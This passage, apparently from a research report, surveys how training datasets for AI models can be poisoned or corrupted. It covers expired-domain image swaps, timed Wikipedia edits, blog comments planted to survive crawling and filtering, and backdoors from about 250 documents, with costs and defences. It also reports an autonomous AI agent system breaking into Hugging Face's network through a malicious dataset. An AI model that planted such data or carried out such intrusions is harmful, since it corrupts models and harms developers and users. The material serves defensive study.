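The autism photographs kept circulating after their removal from Kaggle, and an older study suggests that this is common. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited one of three image datasets. The creators of two of these datasets had withdrawn them in April 2019 after critics raised ethical concerns. One was MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's face recognition dataset, and the other was DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus.

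Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the citing papers. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, or their derivatives, 54 and 73 times respectively. If the sample was typical, there were roughly 275 and 370 uses that year. Some of those projects were probably under way before April 2019, so not every case involves a researcher who sought out withdrawn data. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they missed derivatives they didn't know about and didn't study uses outside published research.

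Most of this use came through derivatives. A popular one was DukeMTMC-ReID, cropped from the DukeMTMC videos to test whether software can recognise the same person again. Other people had cleaned up MS-Celeb-1M, added labels to it, or trained models on it. After the withdrawals, seven derived datasets containing original images were still available, as were 20 GitHub repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The complete original was also on Academic Torrents and Archive.org.

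The datasets' creators could have given clearer warnings. Microsoft said it removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which was not a warning to stop using it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through the project's official channels. Microsoft's licence had banned redistribution of the data, but it was on the website that Microsoft took down, so later users could no longer read it there.

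*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in earlier research. The drop may be partly due to the search method, which used dataset names as keywords and could easily miss a copy or a model under another name.

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls data of this sort "zombie datasets" and cites research that tracked six popular datasets that people kept using after they were withdrawn. It adds that a withdrawn dataset can also remain available as part of another one. A notice at the old address helps somewhat, but even a good one reaches only people who return to the page. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Tiny Images, an image dataset whose page on Papers with Code carried a warning against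 using it. Kaggle's page for the stroke photographs showed only an error, which gave visitors much less information.

Text datasets have much the same problem. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, the scientific part of an open training collection called Dolma. About 12,200 were there, and for 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did almost all the reading for this study, so the percentages are less certain than they look, though the overall scale is probably right.

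Some of those papers were deliberately deceptive, though presumably meant to fool editors and employers rather than language models. In 22% of the matches, the retraction notice cited manipulated peer review or a paper mill (a business that sells fake research), and in 7% it cited invented or falsified data. The papers' effect on models is unclear. In a separate test, Gracia compared a model trained on legal texts, including a dataset full of uncorrected errors in EU law, with the general model it was built from. The legal model was no more likely to prefer the incorrect wording, which suggests that bad training text doesn't always change a model in a way that a test can detect.

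### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The only clear attacker in these cases used a dataset to break into computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in the company's dataset-processing software. The attacker then entered the company's internal network and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the unusual activity.

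Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and contacted the police. It found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets. When it published this account, within days of detecting the intrusion, it was still working out whether the attacker had reached any customer or partner data.

This was malicious code, not data poisoning, but an attacker could combine the two. An intruder who gained permission to edit a popular dataset could change it for everyone who downloaded it afterwards, under the name of a publisher they trusted. This risk makes the finding about public datasets important, although Hugging Face did not report that the stolen credentials would have allowed such edits.

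### Why successful poisoning might be missing from the record

The Kaggle and LAION cases are good evidence that public data can spread through dozens or hundreds of projects before anyone examines it properly. An attacker would benefit from this lack of scrutiny. But none of the cases shows that someone planted data in a public dataset to make a model behave in a certain way, or that a model did so as a result.

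It is hard to know how much to conclude from that, because these faults were unusually easy to recognise once somebody looked. Anyone who recognised Rambo would know that the picture didn't show a stroke patient. Thiel could check images against databases of known abuse images, and the intruder at Hugging Face ran thousands of actions on the company's machines. Someone poisoning the dataset of nurses' answers could write a few hundred sensible-looking replies that favour one supplement, and these wouldn't trigger an alarm or match any list of known bad data.

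The known cases also come largely from published research, because academic papers name their datasets and are easy to search. Springer Nature could search its own catalogue, and a journalist could search Google Scholar, but neither search would find a private model that a company had trained on the same file. Yet commercial models have far more users and would probably be more attractive targets.

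If successful poisoning is nearly always invisible, we would expect to know of no cases whether it has never happened or has happened several times. That is no reason to assume it has happened. Clumsy attempts should be easier to catch than skilful ones, so if a great many people were trying, some would probably have been caught.

Barnett's team is planning to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to learn whether the stroke and diabetes tables were typical. The audit should give a better idea of how common bad medical data is, but it may be much less useful for finding poisoned data, since an attacker could alter only a few records in a genuine patient dataset, leaving the usual gaps in place and adding no duplicates.

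## Poisoning datasets that are lists of links or timed snapshots

An attacker can poison some datasets without publishing them or breaking into them. If a dataset is a list of links, the attacker may be able to buy some of the web addresses on it. If it is a scheduled copy of a site that anyone can edit, a well-timed edit may be enough. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which appeared at a leading security conference in 2024, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out how both attacks would work and what they would cost. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data and studied the resulting damage, while this paper examines how the attacker would get the data in.

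### Why image datasets contain links

Like most maintainers of large image datasets, LAION publishes only links and captions for LAION-5B, because distributing the images would require storing and serving several hundred terabytes and republishing billions of other people's photographs, some of them private. In *Questions, answered*, the group explains that it never releases the images, and that anyone offering a copy with images must have rebuilt it from the links.

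A user runs a program that visits each address on the list and saves whatever the server returns. The user is trusting thousands or millions of servers to return the same pictures the maintainer saw, perhaps years earlier.

Suppose a dataset lists a photograph from the retired mechanic's blog, captioned "restored brake lever". Later he stops paying the lease on his domain, the name visitors type to reach his site. Once the lease lapses, anyone can take over the domain. The new holder can then carry out split-view poisoning by putting a different picture at the photograph's old address. An attacker who keeps paying for the domain doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

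His control is limited, though, because the captions are stored in the list, and he can't edit them or add addresses. He can pair "restored brake lever" with any picture he likes, but to attach a picture to other words he has to find an expired domain whose captions already contain them.

### What the addresses cost

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain in each list in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains they could buy from a registrar (a company that leases domains). They excluded domains held by squatters, who buy lapsed domains to resell, because buying from squatters is often slow and expensive.

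Here are six of the ten:

| Dataset | Released | Links | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
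| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

The buyer pays for a domain and gets every listed image that it used to host. The cost of a given share of a dataset therefore depends on how many images each domain hosted. Imagine a dataset of 100 million links with four expired domains for sale:

| Domain | Listed images | Price per year | Images per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | $12 | 500 |
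| B | 3,000 | $10 | 300 |
| C | 1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| D | 20 | $10 | 2 |

Buying A, B and C costs $32 and gives control of 10,000 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. D costs as much as C and adds almost no images. The researchers ranked the real domains in the same way, by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). The number of images per dollar falls quickly as spending rises. For LAION-400M, $1,000 is almost seventeen times as much money as $60 but buys only roughly five times as many images.

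Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but a new list isn't safe. COYO-700M came out while the study was under way, and on the day of its release someone with $1,000 could have bought 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains expired during that time.

### Whether anyone would have received the poison

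A swapped picture affects only people who download the dataset after the swap, and by 2022 many developers presumably had their copies already. To count new downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests to them for a year. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, which downloading tools skip. Each home page carried a notice offering to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody accepted.

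About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary visitors and web crawlers. The researchers counted a dataset download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each domain, and at least half of the address's requests were for that dataset. For CC-3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. Many of the remaining requests also arrived in the order of the published list. That order is random, so the match would be hard to explain unless a program was working through the list.

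By this count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The true number is probably higher, because the rules miss anyone who split a download between several machines. They also miss people who downloaded only a subset of a large dataset, and the researchers found that people mostly use the billion-image lists through such subsets.

Control of the pictures alone can be enough to change a model. The researchers trained an image-and-text model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, choosing only images on domains that they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model gave the intended wrong label to six of ten target pictures. In a parallel test, Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. (How the required amount of poison varies with the model and the attacker's aim is a larger question,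 which a later section takes up.)

The researchers also checked whether somebody had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, owned by a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images on 4.2 million domains had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

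These checks would probably have caught a large, careless attack but could easily have missed a small one. The CC-3M search covered only domains with more than ten images, and the LAION sample included roughly one in a thousand of the domains with changes.

### Checking files against a hash

The maintainer can defend against swapped pictures by publishing a hash of each picture beside its link, so that the downloading program can reject any file that doesn't match. With a strong hash such as SHA-256, an attacker has no realistic way to make a different picture that matches.

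When the study began, only two face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with such hashes, and few people used them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could check them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six more datasets added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

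According to its documentation, img2dataset by default computes and saves a hash of each image it downloads, but it compares that hash with a published one only if the user turns on a separate setting. A developer could therefore have a hash for every file without having checked any of them against the published hashes.

Developers have a good reason to leave the check off. Websites often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and any such change produces a new hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their 2018 originals. A developer who required matching hashes would lose two thirds of the dataset to exclude a few swapped pictures, if there were any. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

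COYO-700M uses a perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture is resized. This keeps far more of the data than a stricter hash would, but provides much less protection, because researchers have shown how to alter a picture to match another's perceptual hash.

Even a strict hash can't reveal that a file was already bad when the maintainer hashed it, and the same is true of the hashes in a Croissant record. This could matter for LAION-400M, because nobody kept its original image files. Its hashes presumably come from a later download, so if someone had bought a domain and swapped the pictures before that download, the published hashes would match the replacements.

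The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack reveals no new weakness, since it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. Both points seem right, but the reply matters more to developers, because a well-known defence doesn't protect them unless it is used. Three more datasets of links (MMC4, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb) came out after the paper was first posted, and none included the hashes needed for such checks.

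### Editing Wikipedia just before a copy

Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but few developers train on the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, forbids crawling it for this purpose and instead publishes complete copies, known as dumps. If a false edit is on the page when the dump program copies it, the edit stays in that dump even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Timing an edit to exploit this is called frontrunning poisoning. English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of The Pile, a later and more varied collection.

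In 2022 it was easy to predict when an article would be copied. Copying began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikimedia published live progress. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. A program that reached an article nine hours after the start of one run would probably reach it about nine hours after the start of the next.

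A dump doesn't record when each article was copied, so Carlini and colleagues worked out the times from the edits. If an edit made at 9:10 is in the dump and one made at 9:50 isn't, the program copied the article between those times. Most articles have no two edits so close together, but the program copies articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Most predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the reconstructed times. Those times were uncertain by an average of up to 27 minutes, so the researchers assumed an attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within an hour.

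Next they needed to know how long a bad edit lasts. They thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to find out, so they searched 18 months of its edit history for comments that editors typically leave when undoing an edit. They assumed each comment referred to the edit just before it. About 32% of the undone edits had lasted more than an hour.

They then combined the two results conservatively. Suppose the program copied an article between 10:00 and 10:50. An edit made at 10:05 counts as a failure because it may have come too late. An edit made at 9:55 is certain to be included only if it lasts until 10:50, and roughly a third of bad edits last that long, so it counts as a third of a success. The researchers averaged these scores over all articles and tried making every edit somewhat earlier or later than predicted, which gave a best result of 6.5%.

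This figure is best read as the chance, about 1 in 15, that one bad edit to a typical article gets into the dump. Carlini and colleagues describe it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but to poison that much, the attacker would have to edit every article in a single day, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before then.

The 6.5% estimate depends on several assumptions. The researchers picked the best timing adjustment after seeing the results, which slightly overstates the attacker's chance. They also assumed that editors would undo planted edits about as fast as the edits in their sample, which includes only edits that somebody did undo. A subtle falsehood that no editor notices would have a better chance than 6.5% and wouldn't need good timing. The estimate also allows only one attempt, but an attacker could try the same article repeatedly.

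Wikipedias in other languages are often more exposed. Of 35 non-English Wikipedias, 22 had a higher figure than English, and the results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

### Giving editors time to revert

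One defence is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then can't tell when the program will reach a particular page, and has to keep the edit in place all day. Bad edits lasted 2.5 hours on average, about a tenth of a day, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that around 90% of articles would escape poisoning if copying were spread evenly over 24 hours. This assumes the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back each time.

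Holding the copy for a day before releasing it should work better, because Wikimedia could apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, about half are gone within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave roughly a fifth as many in the dump as a five-minute wait. Both defences are least effective for quiet articles and for small Wikipedias with few moderators, and neither helps against an edit that looks correct.

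Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the foundation doesn't appear to have adopted either defence. It changed its dumps in 2026 for other reasons. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), it stopped the mid-month copies in January and began publishing a new kind of export, which it recommends because the files are more stable. An attacker now has one scheduled copy a month to target instead of two.

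Wikimedia also builds the new exports differently, using an internal store of page text, as the Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains. It updates the table of current pages once a day. The timing method from 2022 probably wouldn't carry over directly, since it relied on a program working through the articles in order. But a daily update could create its own predictable moment, and nobody seems to have tested this. The older system also still produces one popular file, which contains the current text of articles without discussion pages or past versions, the sort of file a developer collecting text would want.

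Hashes and delays do little to protect a general web crawl, because there is no earlier copy known to be good and most websites have no volunteers watching for bad edits. An attacker can also plant text in comments on ordinary pages, the method Graf and colleagues studied, without an expired domain or careful timing.

### What has changed since the 2022 count

Nobody seems to have published a new count of these datasets' expired domains in 2025 or 2026. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, illustrates the threat with a 2023 talk by Will Pearce, one of Carlini's co-authors.

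The most widely used list, LAION-5B, has improved somewhat. Hugging Face has disabled a copy of the original and sends visitors to the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that this version gives a hash of each image file along with its address. Developers who check the hash could tell if someone had swapped the image. One earlier LAION-5B release had hashes of only the address and caption, which would still match after a swap.

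But Re-LAION-5B is a cleaned copy of a list from 2022, and more of the domains it links to will have lapsed since then. The two datasets from 2014 and 2015 in the table had about 4% of their links on expired domains when they were seven or eight years old. If LAION's links age in the same way, the share on expired domains today is far higher than the 0.29% to 0.55% that Carlini and colleagues found in the three parts of LAION-5B. The price of buying those domains is harder to guess, because squatters may have bought the ones that hosted the most images. A new count would need little more than domain lookups and a registrar's price list.

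## How planted comments pass through crawling and filtering

Most attempts to reach a model through comments on other people's pages would fail, because many pages have no comment section, text extraction discards parts of a page, and filters reject most pages. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments would get through, using a method they call HalfLife.

### The calculation

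HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page accepts comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to the pages left after the earlier steps. For example, the chance of passing the filters is the share of pages with the comment still in their extracted text that pass them.

To estimate how many pages accept comments, the researchers searched the stored code of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted test comments into saved copies of pages and ran Resiliparse, the program that Olmo 3's developers used to extract text. The extracted text included the comment 71.9% of the time. They then applied the filters for Dolma 3, the dataset used to pretrain Olmo 3, and 5.5% of the pages passed.

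Here is what would happen to a million pages picked at random from the crawl:

| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

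Multiplying the figures for the separate steps gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 186,000 attempts to get a comment into 250 included pages. Graf and colleagues use 250 because other researchers had found that about that many poisoned documents can create a backdoor.

The figure of 186,000 overstates the difficulty of the attack because it includes the roughly 97% of random pages that don't accept comments, which an attacker can recognize and skip. On pages that do accept comments, the chance of inclusion is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so 250 inclusions would take roughly 6,300 comments. The archive that the study sampled contains 2.16 billion pages (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*), of which 3.4%, or about 73 million, would accept comments.

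Most of the pages that are lost are removed by the filters, but probably few of them because of the comment. The language filter, for instance, removes a page because it isn't in English. Figures from Ettinger and colleagues allow a rough check. Their rule-based and language filters kept 15.4% of all documents and 11.6% of the pages with test comments. The difference is small, and part of it may come from the kind of page that has comments rather than from the planted text.

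The sample is so large that chance alone would move the 3.4% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The figure depends much more on what counts as accepting comments. In a larger count, covering 100 of the archive's 100,000 files, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with some kind of comment system, including 84,429 where a visitor could post without creating an account. If those files are of average size, they hold about 2.2 million pages, so about 17% of pages had a comment system and 4% let anyone post. The 3.4% figure is close to the share that let anyone post, so it seems to leave out most pages that ask visitors to register. Registration slows attackers down but doesn't necessarily stop them.

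### What happens before and after those steps

The calculation starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler returns after the comment appears. That chance varies a lot between sites. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) treats each monthly crawl as a partial sample of a changing web. A model in which every site is equally likely to appear didn't fit Common Crawl's history, but one with a stable core of sites that appear in every crawl and a shifting remainder that appear only in some fitted better.

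Common Crawl's crawler visits pages that seldom change less and less often (Common Crawl, 2026). If the mechanic last edited his page about brake cables years ago, the crawler could take a long time to collect a new comment there. But Olmo 3's developers combined 104 archives, so a comment that nobody deletes has many chances to be in one of them.

The calculation also has no term for the removal of duplicates, which cut the web documents that reached that stage of Olmo 3's pipeline by 75%. Removing duplicates probably lowers the attacker's chances by less than that, because many duplicates are repeated captures of a single page, and the pipeline keeps one of them. The step that removes long repeated passages would be more effective against someone who pasted the same long comment on thousands of sites.

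Passing every filter doesn't guarantee that a model trains on the page. Ettinger and colleagues had 9.67 billion web documents in their filtered pool and used 3.15 billion of them in the final pretraining mix. HalfLife's quality step probably accounts for some of this cut, since the developers dropped low-scoring text, but it doesn't cover how much they chose to take from each topic. Those choices favoured science, mathematics and software, so a comment under a programming article would have had better odds of being included than one under a celebrity profile.

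So 0.13% is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Leaving out the crawler's return visits and the final sampling inflates it, while leaving out pages that require registration lowers it.

### Why advertisements don't get through

An attacker could also buy ads to put text on other people's pages, because advertising networks fill slots on millions of sites without asking each owner to approve the wording. But Graf and colleagues found that this text wouldn't reach a training set.

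The researchers first examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl's stored copies. About 93% were empty placeholders, and nearly all the rest were fragments that they couldn't classify. They found a few image banners and no text advertisements. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the scripts that fill the slots.

Some other crawlers do run them, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with an automated browser that loaded everything a human visitor would see. Most slots now held an advertisement, but 76% of the slots displayed it in an iframe, which embeds a different website whose contents the surrounding page can't read, so the advertisement's text never becomes part of the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text. Two thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest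 was stray program code.

Advertising networks use these windows to keep advertisers' material apart from the rest of the page, which happens to protect language models too. Blogs usually write comments straight into the page next to the article, so comments have no such barrier. The finding also doesn't extend to sponsored articles or banners that a site's owner places by hand. The researchers left these out because the owner chooses what appears, which would make them hard to use on a large scale.

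### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This might remove poison as a side effect, so Graf and colleagues tested it on pages that had already passed the quality filters. They planted one of four kinds of poison in each page, split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

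| What they planted | What had to survive | Pages tested | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in response to a trigger | The trigger and the nonsense | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger that makes a model repeat its instructions | The word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

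Paraphrasing changes the wording and tries to keep the meaning. A rewriting model is likely to drop the exact string of characters that a backdoor depends on, because the string looks like a mistake, but a claim that one brake cable is better than another survives as long as the paraphrase keeps the meaning.

In the harmful-answer attack, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Training on the rewritten pages would mostly expose a model to harmful answers without the trigger. This would defeat the backdoor but leave harmful text in the developer's training data.

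If these rates held across a whole training set, an attacker facing rewriting would need to post about 1.5 times as many comments to plant a claim and about 15 times as many to keep this trigger. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against crude backdoors but a poor one against slanted opinions, and it works only if the developer discards the original pages. The test used one rewriting model with one short instruction, and a model told to leave out doubtful claims might do better.

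Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers that its developers generated from Reddit. Nobody seems to have measured how many planted claims would survive this rewriting.

### Protections on the websites themselves

Graf and colleagues posted their comments on private copies of WordPress that they had set up, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites or their readers. WordPress is the software behind 85% of the pages with comments in their larger count. The comments appeared on the test sites without a login, both kinds of crawler captured the text, and Resiliparse kept it.

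This shows that a published comment can reach the extracted text, but a live site has to publish the comment first. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages are open, because they could see a page's comments in its stored code but not the checks that the site runs on its server.

WordPress has several such checks. WordPress' *populate_options*, the code that sets a new site's options, turns on a rule that automatically publishes comments only from people who already have an approved comment. A stranger's first comment on such a site should therefore wait for the owner's approval. The researchers' test result probably applies best to sites whose owners have relaxed this rule. WordPress' *Comment moderation* describes the other checks, which hold back comments with an unusual number of links or with words on the owner's list. An owner can also choose to approve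 every comment by hand.

Many sites add a commercial spam filter. Akismet, which sells one, claims that it has blocked more than 574 billion pieces of spam, protects over 100 million websites and is 99.99% accurate. These figures are the company's own and describe the spam it usually handles. A polite comment about brake cables may be harder to recognise as spam.

Moderation and spam filters could greatly increase the number of comments an attacker has to submit. If they stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to submit about 63,000 instead of 6,300, which is still a tiny number by the standards of comment spam. The attack would be much harder if the filters stopped 999 in 1,000, because it would then take over six million submissions and there would be a good chance of somebody noticing. No one has measured what share of comments written to influence a model these filters stop.

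### Other crawlers and other pipelines

Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' crawlers, which may visit different pages at different times. They also ran only one set of filters. *FLUX* notes that published pipelines share a similar basic design, but similar designs can still keep different pages.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three widely used text extraction programs, then applied identical filtering and duplicate removal to each result. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. The filters run on the extracted text, so the same page can pass with one program and fail with another.

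The three programs also treat comments differently. Trafilatura is designed to keep a wider range of material than jusText, including lists, tables and comments, while jusText looks for blocks of full sentences. FineWeb's developers use Trafilatura and Nvidia uses jusText for its Nemotron-CC dataset, so the 71.9% that Graf and colleagues measured with Resiliparse may not hold for either dataset.

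Li and colleagues recommend running several extraction programs and keeping every page that survives filtering with any of them, which gave them up to 71% more text without lowering the trained models' scores. They did not study poisoning, but the method would presumably let in more bad text too, because a page with a planted comment would have several chances to get through.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that started with 245 billion raw pages, some from outside crawling companies and some from a selected part of Common Crawl. The developers sorted the pages by subject and gave each subject its own filters. English and science pages had to reach a minimum quality score, while mathematics pages did not go through a quality classifier. A single inclusion rate would mean little for a pipeline like this, because the same comment could have very different chances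 of being included under a news story and under a lesson on fractions.

Whether a planted comment survives filtering also depends on the language of the page. The Dolma 3 filters discard pages that aren't in English, but a developer building a Finnish model would want to keep the Finnish ones. Graf and colleagues suggest that such a developer may be easier to attack, since an attacker needs fewer planted comments to reach the same share of a smaller body of text. They also note that developers who publish their data sources and tools give attackers more information to use, though it remains unclear how much this helps in practice.

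### Changes that could keep comments out

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline, none of which they tested. The first is to remove comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. The second is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and the third is to compare successive crawls to find new comments.

Removing comments would need little new software. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists one setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content and another that skips chosen parts of a page. Trafilatura can also leave comments out, and its documentation suggests doing so to save time. But these settings depend on recognising a comment section from the page's code, and websites label their comments in many ways. A test like HalfLife's, run with the settings on, would show how many comments they miss.

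The bigger drawback of removing comments is that it also removes good text. Discussion is the main content of forums and help sites, and Olmo 3's developers built training data from Reddit. A developer could strip comments from news sites and blogs while keeping forums, but then an attacker could post on the forums instead. Filtering comments separately from the rest of the page would avoid some of this loss. A high-scoring article would then no longer help a one-line comment below it pass the filter, although a short, sensible recommendation might well pass by itself.

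Giving less weight to open pages would affect only about 4% of the crawl, if the larger count is typical. But it would penalise the mechanic's whole article because strangers can comment on it, and small hobby sites may be the only source for some of what they cover. Moderation is invisible from outside, so a blog whose owner reads every comment would be treated the same as an abandoned one.

Comparing crawls would be more precise where earlier copies exist, but often they don't. Vaughan and Nagel report that 783 million pages (about 36%) in the December 2025 archive were at addresses Common Crawl had never visited before. For a page the crawler rarely visits, the previous copy could be years old. The software would also have to find the comments in both copies and compare only those, because other parts of a page can change too. Common Crawl's statistics from late 2024 show that monthly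 archives share almost no identical content, partly because each crawl fetches different pages and partly, no doubt, because small details on a page change all the time.

Even then, most new comments are honest, so a developer might do better to hold them back for a few crawls, much as Wikimedia could delay its dumps. This would help on sites where someone deletes bad comments, but a planted comment on the mechanic's blog would probably still be there after the delay.

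Website owners could also make posting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast one visitor can post, or using tools that detect repetitive comments. Because so many of the pages run WordPress, Graf and colleagues think that platform's choices could protect a large part of the web. WordPress already holds back comments from first-time commenters by default, so much of the remaining benefit would have to come from sites that have turned this off, some of which may no longer be maintained.

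## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

An attacker might need to supply a fixed share of a model's training data, or a fixed number of documents. These amounts may be similar for a small training set, but they are very different for a large one. Suppose a backdoor takes 0.1% of the tokens, the rate that Zhang and colleagues used in a 2024 study. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million fairly long documents, and the number would double whenever developers doubled their data. If a few hundred documents are enough however large the training set is, adding clean data gives no protection, and a larger crawl gives the attacker more places to plant them.

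Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given share of poisoned data always meant the same number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

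Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce nonsense when it sees the trigger. The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken.

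With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
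| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The backdoor also appeared after the models had been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

The researchers tested 100 and 250 poisoned documents but nothing in between, so the exact threshold is unknown. They also varied the number of documents but not their typical length, so the experiment can't show whether documents or tokens are the better measure of how much poison is needed. This matters for the estimate by Graf and colleagues that an attacker would need to get comments into 250 pages, because a 40-word comment is only about 53 tokens. Matching the 420,000 tokens of poison in this experiment would take nearly 8,000 such comments.

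### How constant the number is

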